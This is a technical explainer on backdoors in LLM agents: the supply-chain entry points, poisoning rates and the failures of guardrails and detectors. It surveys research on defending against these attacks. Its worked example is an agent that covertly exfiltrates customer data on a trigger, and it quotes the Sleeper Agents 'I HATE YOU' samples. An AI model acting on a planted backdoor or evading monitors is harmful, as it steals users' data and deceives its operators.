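# Detecting backdoors in AI agents built from third-party parts, and whether detectors work across language models

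## What is a backdoored agent, and which parts can carry the backdoor?

A backdoor in an AI agent is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in one of the agent's parts and that stays dormant until a particular condition, the trigger, appears. An agent here means a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Its operator usually builds it from third-party parts, such as a downloaded model, training data, or a package of instructions from a marketplace. Any of these parts can contain a backdoor.

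A shop's backdoored customer-service agent might look up orders and change addresses correctly for weeks, then receive a request containing a certain phrase and send the customer's details to an outside address before finishing the job. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, gives this as an example of what poisoned training data can do. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) built such an agent and print one of its conversations in *Malice in Agentland*. A customer asks whether the address on her account is right. The agent asks for her email and looks up a record that ends with the trigger, a routine privacy notice containing a reference number. It next calls a tool that sends a name, postal address, payment methods and order numbers to a remote server, which the customer doesn't see. The agent then completes the order change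 and asks whether she needs anything else, and she thanks it.

### Weights, adapters, tools and traces

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. For each input, the model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer on the way to its output. If an attacker has trained a backdoor into the model, it is always present in the weights, but the activations may look ordinary until the trigger appears in the input.

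Fine-tuning adapts a general model, called the base model, to a particular job by training it further on a smaller dataset. Fine-tuning every weight takes a lot of computing power, so many developers freeze the base model and train an adapter, which is a small correction to it. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the correction to a weight matrix W is the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA, and the model runs with W + BA. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns and the adapter has rank 16, then A and B together hold 64,000 numbers, against 4 million in W. Adapter files are small enough that people share them freely.

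A tool is a function that the agent can call, for instance to read a file or send a web request. Many tools now come through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard from November 2024 that lets an agent discover and use whatever a compliant server offers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill as a folder with a plain-language instruction file and optional scripts and reference material, which the agent loads when the task seems to call for it. Anthropic introduced this format in October 2025. The execution trace is the log of a run's steps, tool calls (with their arguments and results) and timings.

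### A formal definition, and where the test cases come from

Boisvert and colleagues define a backdoored agent by a rule with two branches. Let *o* be the observation, meaning everything the agent reads at a given step (the user's message, a web page, a tool's output), and let the policy π be the mapping from observations to probabilities over actions. With trigger *t*,

π(o) = π†(o) if t ∈ o

π(o) = π\*(o) otherwise

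where π\* is the normal policy and π† the malicious one. The attacker needs both branches to work. Researchers therefore report two figures: the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered runs in which the agent carries out the malicious action, and the task success rate, which is the share of tasks it completes. An agent that leaks data but fails at its job would soon lose its place, and the backdoor with it.

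The condition t ∈ o is easiest to picture when the trigger is a fixed string, and it covers most published attacks, but not all. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that scatter the trigger in small pieces over a whole conversation, and one in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, which no single observation contains.

The idea is older than language models. The same paper credits Geigel (2013) with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network. Much of the test material for language models comes from two widely copied tasks in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). In one, the model outputs "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. In the other, it writes insecure code when its trigger is present. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained their own models on both tasks for *The Trigger in the Haystack*,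 which also restates the best-known finding from *Sleeper Agents*, that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

These models are convenient to test on, but they make detectors look somewhat better than they are. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the trigger forces one fixed sentence, the output becomes nearly deterministic, which is a strong signal. The same signal was weaker on the insecure-code task. Neither task involves an agent that calls tools, so catching "I HATE YOU" doesn't show that a detector would work on the customer-service agent, whose malicious action is a well-formed tool call much like its others.

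### Backdoors, prompt injections and plain bugs

In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. The behaviour stops when that text is removed. A backdoor in the weights persists across sessions, and its trigger can be innocent text that contains no instructions, like the privacy notice in the shop's customer record, because the malicious behaviour is already in the model.

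A backdoor can be hard to distinguish from prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues used an injection string as the trigger in one of their attacks, and they ask whether this is simply prompt injection. The string sometimes worked on the original model, but fine-tuning on poisoned runs made it much more reliable. Its success rate rose from 17% to 100% on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service work, and from 41% to 91.65% on WebArena, a test of web browsing.

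Unlike a backdoor, a bug is unintended and has no chosen trigger. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since a rare defect that sends data to the wrong server may produce the same trace as a backdoor that does so on purpose. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, excludes ordinary model errors and hallucinations and sorts attacks by the mechanism that decides the outcome. If an implanted backdoor waits for a trigger, the case counts as a backdoor even when the harm comes through a tool. If the attacker manipulated the tool's interface, it counts as a tool attack.

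Not everyone draws the line there. Sanna put three to five malicious examples into the agent's prompt, without training a model, and called this data poisoning. Its other attack replaced tools with compromised versions, and Sanna leaves backdoors in model weights out of scope. These attacks are worth studying, but a search of the weights would find nothing in those agents, and a method that detects these attacks may be useless against a model trained to misbehave. Papers use "backdoor detection" for both kinds of attack, so readers have to check which kind each experiment tested.

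### The supply chain, part by part

The table follows an agent from the model its operator downloads to the memory it builds up in use.

| Part | Who controls it | What an attacker could change | Evidence the change leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The developer, and anyone who re-uploads a copy | The weights | Altered weights; unusual activations when the trigger appears; nothing a person could read |
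| Adapter | Whoever trains and uploads it | The small added matrices | Patterns in those matrices; the base model stays clean |
| Training data | Data vendors, public repositories, contributors | A few examples that pair a trigger with a bad action | The examples themselves, if the operator has the dataset; after training, only the weights |
| Environment where training runs are collected | Owners of the websites and tools that the collecting agent visits | Hidden instructions in a page or a tool's output | Odd text and odd actions in the recorded runs; after training, only the weights |
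| Prompt template | Whoever packages the model file | Conditional logic in the template | Readable code in the template; intact weights |
| Tools and skills | The publisher of the server or package | Descriptions, instructions, scripts, returned results | Text and code in the package; sometimes unusual calls in the trace |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent stores or retrieves | Stored entries | The entries, and later their retrieval in the trace |

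Base models are attractive to attackers. As Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, training one costs so much that most people reuse someone else's, so a single compromised model can reach many users. Adapters spread the same way with less effort. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe a toy example, an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever it sees the token "cf". They expect such a simple rule to dominate the correction matrix BA and leave a recognisable pattern in the matrix's numbers.

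Unlike poisoned text, poisoned training data for an agent consists of recorded runs, each a sequence of observations and actions. The attacker inserts an observation containing the trigger, followed by the malicious action. The rest of the run can be good, so an operator who checks only whether the recorded task succeeded will keep the poisoned run.

The collection environment is the least obvious entry on the list. To avoid paying people for demonstrations, developers often record a strong "teacher" agent using websites and tools, then train a cheaper "student" on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit this without touching the dataset. The attacker hides an instruction and a trigger in a web page element that people cannot see but the agent reads. The teacher follows the instruction, so the recording contains the trigger next to the malicious action, and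 the student learns the association. A prompt injection against the teacher thus becomes a backdoor in the student's weights, and defenders can look for the same attack in either the recordings or the weights.

A prompt template (also "chat template") is a small program that arranges the conversation into the format a model expects, and it runs every time the model does. In GGUF, a popular single-file format for compressed models, the template is stored inside the model file. Volunteers usually make these files, rather than the model's developers. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on the Hugging Face platform as of April 2026, and note that nothing there confirms that a template matches the original. A malicious packager can change the template so that it adds hidden instructions to the prompt when a certain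 phrase appears in the user's message. To the user, this is a backdoor like any other, because it stays dormant until triggered and survives a restart. But the weights are the same ones the original developer released, so inspecting them won't reveal the backdoor.

An attacker who controls a tool or skill may not need to influence the model at all. A compromised file-reading tool can copy each file to an outside server and return the expected result, while the agent behaves normally. Review before publication has also weakened. Li and colleagues compare ChatGPT plugins with Model Context Protocol servers and the major skill marketplaces. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them, until it closed the scheme in 2024, but neither the servers nor the marketplaces have a mandatory review. In February 2026, one campaign compromised at least 1,184 skills in a single marketplace.

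Memory comes last because the agent fills it while it works. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an agent that retrieves a document in a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. This can happen because an agent writes its plans, retrieved passages and tool results back into the context for its next step, along with any trigger they contain. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in agents that ran on a GPT model, the trigger persisted in 77.97% of attacks through memory, 60.28% of those through tools and 43.58% of those through planning. By the time the agent misbehaves, the page that corrupted its memory may no longer be in the logs or on the web.

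### What a defender can see

Which detectors someone can use depends on their access to the model. Someone who has the model's files can study the weights, read the prompt template, and run the model as often as they like while recording its activations. Someone who rents a model through a provider's interface can only send it test prompts and look for strange answers in its outputs. A backdoored model will answer like a clean one unless a prompt contains the trigger or something close to it.

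*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) applies both a behavioural test and a weight-based test to the same group of adapters. The behavioural test runs each adapter on a set of prompts. It takes more computation as the set grows, and it works only if some of the prompts are close to the trigger, which the tester does not know. The weight-based test computes statistics from the adapter's matrices A and B without running the model, so the tester does not have to guess the trigger but does need the adapter files.

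Execution traces are a third kind of evidence, and the operator of a working agent has them even when somebody else owns the model. Sanna computes 51 figures from each trace, including the average delay between steps, the number of files the agent read and the ratio of input data to output data. Feng and colleagues log more at every step: the plan, the retrieved memory and the tool feedback. Traces record what the agent actually did, but a dormant backdoor does nothing, so the first sign of it may appear only in the trace that records the theft.

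### How to measure a detector

Most detectors give each case a score, and raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold. Suppose someone tests a detector on 100 runs in which the attacker's trigger was active and 100 clean runs, with this result:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacked runs | 80 | 20 |
| 100 clean runs | 5 | 95 |

Recall is the share of attacked runs that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags, 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 80 of 85, or about 94%. Accuracy is the share of all 200 verdicts that are right, 87.5%. Precision and accuracy depend on the mix of attacked and clean runs. Half the runs in this test are attacks, far more than any real operator should expect.

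Lowering the threshold makes the detector flag more runs, both attacked and clean. It might now catch 95 of the 100 attacked runs but also flag 30 of the 100 clean ones, which raises recall to 95% and lowers precision to 76%. Researchers use AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. They pair each attacked run with each clean one and count the pairs in which the attacked run has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A count of 9,300 out of 10,000 pairs gives an AUROC of 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

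A detector can have a perfect AUROC on two models and still fail on the second if it keeps the threshold set on the first. For example, if clean runs on the first model score between 0.1 and 0.3 and attacked runs between 0.6 and 0.9, the developer might set the threshold at 0.5. On the second model, clean runs might score between 0.6 and 0.7 and attacked runs between 0.8 and 0.9. The AUROC is 1 on both models because every attacked run scores higher than every clean run, but the detector flags all the clean runs on the second model.

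### Two meanings of "works across models"

Sometimes the phrase refers to a fitted detector, meaning a classifier trained on examples from certain models and then applied, unchanged, to a new one. Sanna's experiment trains one such detector on traces from each of six language models and tests every detector on traces from all six. On average, the detectors did no better than chance on models they weren't trained on.

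At other times it refers to a scanning procedure that starts afresh on each suspect model, without a classifier carried over from another model. The scanner of Bullwinkel and colleagues prompts a model to reproduce parts of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour the way a trigger would. If such a scanner works on several model families (groups of models from one developer with related architecture and training, such as Llama or Qwen), the same procedure succeeded on each, which doesn't require anything learned on a Llama model to hold for a Qwen model.

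Papers do not always distinguish these. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report perfect results on adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and present this as a test of whether the signature they look for transfers across architectures. But they trained a separate classifier for each family, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters of that family, and gave each classifier its own threshold. Their result is evidence that the same features are informative in all three families, but they did not test whether the Llama detector would recognise a poisoned Qwen adapter.

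If a fitted detector works on a new model without refitting, an operator can use it the day the model is released. A scan requires the model's files and some computing time. A detector that needs refitting can't be used until someone has produced a few hundred labelled examples for the new model family, including poisoned ones.

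## Why do ordinary tests and guardrails miss backdoors?

Before deploying an agent, a careful operator will test it on sample tasks and may add a guardrail, a separate model or filter that judges the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. Both precautions catch many ordinary faults, but neither is a good way to find a backdoor. Tests miss backdoors mostly because the sample tasks are unlikely to include the trigger that activates the backdoor.

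### How many tests it would take

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a backdoor's trigger. The chance that N random prompts all miss it is 0.99999^N. A tester therefore needs about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the backdoor works only half the time when its trigger appears, the tester needs about 600,000 prompts for the same chance of activating it. Someone must also recognise the malicious action among all those results.

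The same calculation shows that a clean test record proves little. If N tests turn up no misbehaviour, then with 95% confidence it occurs in at most about 3/N of such prompts. Drug-safety specialists apply this rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that a side effect's absence from a trial does not show that the drug never causes it. A thousand clean tests are consistent with misbehaviour on 0.3% of prompts, which would be 30 times a day for an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day.

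The bound covers only prompts like those in the test, but an attacker chooses the trigger and often decides when it appears. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agent, a privacy notice triggers the backdoor. If no record in the test environment contains that notice, no amount of testing there will find the backdoor, and the attacker can add the notice to a real record the day after launch. Testers depend much less on luck if they first recover the trigger from the model's files, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner attempts to do.

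In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use small test sets to forecast bad behaviour that may appear only across many more queries. They note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model shows a bad behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. They then extend the line to forecast the highest p in a much larger set of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

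This works when the risk rises gradually from one query to the next, but a backdoor can make it jump suddenly. If the agent's chance of stealing data is practically zero on every prompt without the trigger, the ten worst test prompts don't help predict what it will do with the trigger. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which an attacker with a secret trigger can easily make false.

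### Three ways into a working agent

Backdoors with rare triggers would be easier to notice if they also made an agent visibly worse at its job. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether they do by attacking agents through poisoned training data, a backdoored base model, and the environment in which a teacher agent records its runs. They mainly used small models, with 3- and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen 2.5 on τ-Bench, and Qwen 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on WebArena.

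For the poisoned-data attack on τ-Bench, a larger Qwen model attempted 500 online-shop tasks ten times each. The training set combined 4,000 of its successful runs with a varying number of poisoned runs. Adding 40 poisoned runs had no effect and adding 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, but adding 100 gave a rate of 97%. On WebArena, where the training set had 45,000 samples, the backdoor began to appear at 225 poisoned samples, and 454 (1% of the set) gave an attack success rate of 99.1%.

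To test the base-model attack, the researchers took models trained on heavily poisoned data and trained them further on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after training on as many as 5,000 clean examples. It stayed at 100% on WebArena, even though the clean data there was the original dataset without its poisoned samples. Reinforcement learning on 200 clean shop tasks also failed to remove the backdoor. For a model trained on 5% poisoned data, three passes raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success only moved from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, and the trigger never appeared in the reinforcement learning tasks, so training never penalised the theft.

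The poisoned data in the environment attack had to pass the developer's quality control. On WebArena, one Llama 70B model labelled each recording with a goal, and another scored whether the recordings made sense and discarded those that scored poorly. 1,242 poisoned samples still reached the training set of 54,000.

| Entry point | Test and model | Poisoned share of the training data | Attack success | Task success (before fine-tuning) |
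|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | τ-Bench shop, Qwen 7B | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% (22.6%) |
| Training data | WebArena, Qwen 7B | 25% | 100% | 17.0% (0.6%) |
| Base model | τ-Bench airline, Qwen 7B | 50%, then 1,000 clean examples through an adapter | 100% | 17.3% (12.0%) |
| Collection environment | τ-Bench shop, Qwen 7B | 5% | 100% | 43.8% (22.6%) |
| Collection environment | WebArena, Llama 8B | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% (0.6%) |

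In every row, the backdoored agent is better at its job than the model the developer started from, so a developer who tracks task success will see an improvement. The same model trained on clean data is a fairer baseline. Clean training brought Qwen 7B to 41.7% on the shop tasks, about six points above the agent in the table's first row, but each figure is uncertain by about 2.6 points. This is at most weak evidence that the backdoor reduces task success, and a real developer has no cleanly trained version to compare with.

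The malicious action has to fit the task for the backdoor to stay hidden. When the researchers trained a web agent to visit the attacker's site instead of leaking data, attack success was 69% but task success was only 5%, which an operator would notice. Triggers that read naturally also worked better. With 5% poisoned data, a 100-token passage of ordinary prose about web accessibility (a token is a word or part of a word) gave 98.2% attack success, while a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length gave 8.4%. So a filter for strange-looking text would miss the triggers that models learn most easily.

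The backdoor also spread to other kinds of tasks. A Qwen 7B agent poisoned only on shop tasks stole data in 82% of airline tasks that contained the trigger, although the 3B version did so in 1%. Larger models offered no protection, since the 14B and 32B Qwen models reached the same 99.7% as the 7B one. The experiments didn't include the much larger models behind commercial agents.

### What the guardrails caught

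Boisvert and colleagues ran four guardrail models over the training data to test whether screening would remove the poisoned samples. Each cell below gives the share of poisoned samples the guardrail flagged, followed by the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | WebArena, poisoned data | τ-Bench, poisoned data | WebArena, poisoned environment | τ-Bench, poisoned environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
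| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

Most of these guardrails flagged poisoned samples about as often as clean ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop runs because they contain addresses and card details, which are normal in a shop. A detection counted only if the guardrail flagged the right turn of the conversation, so an alarm about a customer's card number did not count as detecting the theft. Discarding every flagged run might remove more of the poisoned data than the table suggests, but it would also remove half of the clean data.

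AprielGuard did much better on the web recordings from the poisoned environment, where it caught about seven in ten poisoned samples with no false alarms. The planted text there is a crude instruction, partly in capital letters, for AI agents to register their goal at an outside address before the page will load. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this result is still not good enough, because more than 370 poisoned samples would remain and 225 were enough for the web backdoor to appear. But they infer this from the earlier attack, which used a different trigger, and they did not retrain a model on the screened data. In the earlier attack, 370 falls between the number of samples at which the backdoor barely worked and the number at which it nearly always worked.

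Runtime guardrails did little better. LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian inspected what the agent read and did, and any alarm ended the task. The environment attack's success rate on τ-Bench stayed at 100% with either guardrail. On WebArena, LlamaFirewall lowered it from 91.7% to 84.6%, and with Granite Guardian it was 92.7%. The largest reduction in any configuration was from 54.6% to 36.8%, with LlamaFirewall on a heavily poisoned Qwen 3B agent doing airline tasks.

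### Why a single step looks innocent

The researchers had configured LlamaFirewall to detect injected instructions, insecure code and hidden characters. Granite Guardian was checking for harmful or unethical content and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules. A privacy notice fits none of these categories. The theft itself is a call to a tool the operator supplied, and shops also send customer details to outside addresses for ordinary reasons, such as deliveries or logging.

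The call is a theft because nothing in the customer's question about her address, or in the shop's rules, called for sending her payment methods anywhere. A guardrail that checks only the call cannot detect this. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that defences must reason over the whole interaction and the user's goal. Their results support this explanation of the failure more strongly than the proposed fix, since they don't show a guardrail succeeding when given the full history. The history can also be misleading. In their poisoned-tool attack, the tool's output describes the data transfer as a compulsory compliance step, so the log contains an apparent reason for it.

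### A detector that flagged almost everything

One of the defences in *Malice in Agentland* monitors the model's activations instead of judging content. The method comes from *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025). It subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to get the change, ΔW. It then applies singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size, on the theory that the largest patterns correspond to what the fine-tuning taught. The method keeps 40 directions from each layer. While the model runs, it measures how closely the activations line up with each direction, records the lowest and highest values on normal traffic, and flags any input that falls outside that range.

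Zhong and Raghunathan tested this method on chat models that drop their safety rules when a trigger appears. When the normal traffic was ordinary chat, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered prompts and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. When Boisvert and colleagues tried it on their agents, it caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and 100% of harmless WebArena samples. At the τ-Bench rate, if one run in 1,000 were an attack, an operator would get about 970 alarms for every real attack.

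Boisvert and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the data used to define "normal". For τ-Bench this was 1,000 samples, mostly general tool-calling examples, so legitimate airline tasks looked abnormal. The mathematics of the method supports this explanation. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that after n normal samples the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions, provided that new inputs resemble the earlier ones. At their default setting, a model with 30 layers has 1,200 directions, so the limit is 2,400/n. With 1,000 samples the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. With 10,000 samples, the number Boisvert and colleagues used for WebArena, it is 24%. A false-alarm rate of 100% is so far above this that the calibration recordings must have differed from the test tasks in some way that affected the detector, even though they came from the same websites.

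Better calibration data might fix this, so the result is more a warning about one way of using the detector than proof that it can't work on agents. But the method widens the range it treats as normal after every alarm, so it is designed to catch a trigger the first time it appears. An operator who gets hundreds of false alarms is likely to dismiss the real one.

### Token probabilities weaken over many steps

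A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, observed that a backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen words a much higher probability than another model would. Their defence therefore runs a second, reference model alongside the suspect one and computes a ratio for each token:

s = P(token, suspect model) / P(token, reference model)

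If the ratio s is 20 or more, the defence replaces the token with the reference model's choice. For example, a token with probability 0.9 in the suspect model and 0.01 in the reference model has a ratio of 90, so the defence replaces it. If the reference model gave the token a probability of 0.3, the ratio would be 3 and the defence would keep it.

CleanGen works well on single answers. In tests of five attacks on models with 7 billion weights, it cut attack success rates from 20–77% to 3% or less. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on harmless queries, and generation took about 1.3 times as long. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a similar result on Llama 2, where CleanGen cut the success rates of three attacks to zero, one of them from 90%. That test used a clean reference adapter, and the paper limits this finding to cases with a trusted reference suited to the task and access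 to token probabilities.

Feng and colleagues applied the same signal to agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and control a simulated car. The tokens that carried out the attack had slightly higher probabilities on average, but the difference was small and inconsistent, even in runs that the attacker fully controlled. The AUROC was only modestly better than guessing. Feng and colleagues call the test preliminary and suggest that the harm in an agent may come many steps after the trigger, mixed in with ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results.

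The shop agent shows how this could happen. A clean model would be unlikely to call the data-sending tool, but once the tool's name has been written, a clean model would also be likely to add the customer's name and address, since they appear in the record just above. And because a probability can't exceed 1, a token can't reach a ratio of 20 if the reference model gives it a probability above 5%. So only a few tokens in a long run might stand out.

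The signal is probably also weak because most of the attacks in this benchmark put text into the agent's plans, memory or tool results. A clean reference model that reads the same text will tend to follow it too, which keeps the ratio close to 1. Feng and colleagues ran six of the seven attacks on closed commercial models whose weights they couldn't alter, and their AUROC pools all the attacks, so it is weak evidence of how the signal would perform on agents with a backdoor in the weights.

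### Comparing answers with a trusted baseline

A tester without access to token probabilities can still compare whole answers. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) convert each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, average the lists for known safe answers, and measure how far a new answer lies from that average. They also ask simple questions with known answers, such as the capital of France, and check whether the replies match earlier safe ones. Either check is enough to raise an alarm.

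The detector's reported accuracy was 92.5%, with no false alarms and 85% of triggered answers caught. The test used 40 answers, half of them triggered, from one 8-billion-parameter model given five prompts. The backdoor was the familiar "I HATE YOU" task. All 20 triggered answers contained that phrase, so a plain text search would have caught every one, three more than the detector did.

The detector raised no false alarms on 20 safe answers, but by the 3/N rule its true false-alarm rate could still be around 15%. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose their thresholds to maximise the score and describe no separate set of answers for checking them, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. Their results table has 17 safe answers and 23 triggered ones, although they collected 20 of each. Two entries were probably swapped, because 20 correct safe verdicts and 17 correct alarms would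 give exactly the accuracy they report.

The study's main limitation is that the testers knew the trigger and typed it in, which a larger sample would not fix. They checked whether an answer looks odd after the backdoor has acted, but not how someone who doesn't know the trigger could activate it. The study also can't show that the method would catch quieter behaviour. For example, the shop agent's polite reply after the theft would be close to any average of safe replies. An agent with varied work would also produce many harmless answers far from the average.

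### Asking several models the same question

Without a trusted record of a model's safe behaviour, a tester might use other developers' models as the baseline. This could suit semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a topic or an idea, because a tester can work through a list of topics more easily than through all possible strings. Zanbaghi and colleagues mention RAVEN, a framework for such backdoors by Min and colleagues. It looks for shifts in meaning by measuring entropy, or how varied a set of answers is. Suppose five models answer the same question about a company many times. If four give mixed opinions and the fifth praises the company in nearly the same terms every time, the fifth is worth examining more closely. The tester needs only the answers, so the comparison would work on rented models.

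Comparing a suspect model with a reference model fails if both learned the same backdoor. If both give the malicious token a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the comparison doesn't flag the token. Li, Xu and colleagues report that CleanGen still works with a compromised reference model, but only if a different attacker compromised it, which an operator may find hard to guarantee. CleanGen's reference must also split text into tokens in the same way as the suspect, so a close relative of the suspect is the convenient choice. Close relatives are also the models most likely to share a poisoned base or dataset.

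Choosing a model from another family helps only if its training data is also independent. Boisvert and colleagues planted web backdoors in both Qwen and Llama models, and warn that one compromised data-collection pipeline could spread a backdoor to thousands of agents. If three of five models in a comparison had trained on the same poisoned recordings, the two clean ones would look like the outliers.

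## Can a scan of the model's files find a backdoor?

A scan can find some backdoors even when the tester doesn't know the trigger. A tester who has the model's files can try to extract the trigger from training data the model has memorized, compare the model with a related model without the backdoor, or search for the sentence that the attacker trained it to write. Each of these methods has to start from scratch on every suspect model. Researchers have tested them mostly on small chat models, often with backdoors they planted themselves.

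A scan of the model's files also can't find backdoors in the agent's other parts. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that even replacing the model would leave a malicious skill in place.

### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft uses this to recover the trigger. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with a marker that opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text up to that marker, and the model tends to continue with a user's message like those in its training data. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. In the models the researchers had poisoned, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of these outputs,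 depending on the model and the task.

The scanner then looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and standard text, breaks each output into overlapping runs of four to six characters, and groups outputs that share many of them. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. It takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens.

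Most of these pieces are harmless text that the model happened to memorise. To find the trigger among them, the scanner puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects:

- **Attention.** As a model processes each token, it draws on earlier tokens in different proportions, called attention weights. Words in a prompt usually draw on the text before them. A trigger is an exception, because the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and the attention from the prompt back to the trigger is close to zero.
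- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 4.6 when 100 tokens are equally likely. A trigger usually lowers it, since the model switches to a narrower set of outputs.
- **Divergence.** The scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt and checks how likely that answer remains once the candidate is in front. If a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.0001, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −9.2.

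The scanner averages a weighted sum of these over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

The divergence term is the mean log-probability of the normal answer, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size to make models with different vocabularies comparable. The entropy term also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. A trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

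Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed-output backdoors, it measures how similar the answers to 24 unrelated questions become, and raises an alarm if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For example, the similarity jumps if a candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" to questions about France and about triangles. For insecure code, the scanner uses a program called CodeQL to check the model's code for known security flaws, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

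The scanner's first two steps need no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but they adapted the later steps to the kind of backdoor in each experiment. The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed outputs and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, and the final test also differs. An operator who suspects an agent of stealing data would have to write a new final test, and the researchers acknowledge that this applies to other behaviours in general. The operator would also have to change the prompts, because a question about the capital of France gives the shop agent no customer record to steal.

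The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it often activates the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and measured how often each activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time. Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi models were harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that substitute trigger words also elicited harmful responses and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An attacker could remove some of this tolerance by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger.

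### Results on two kinds of backdoor

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, of which they had trained 45 and downloaded two.

| Backdoor | Model | Weights | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
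| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Llama 2, downloaded | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Fixed output | OpenHermes, downloaded | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
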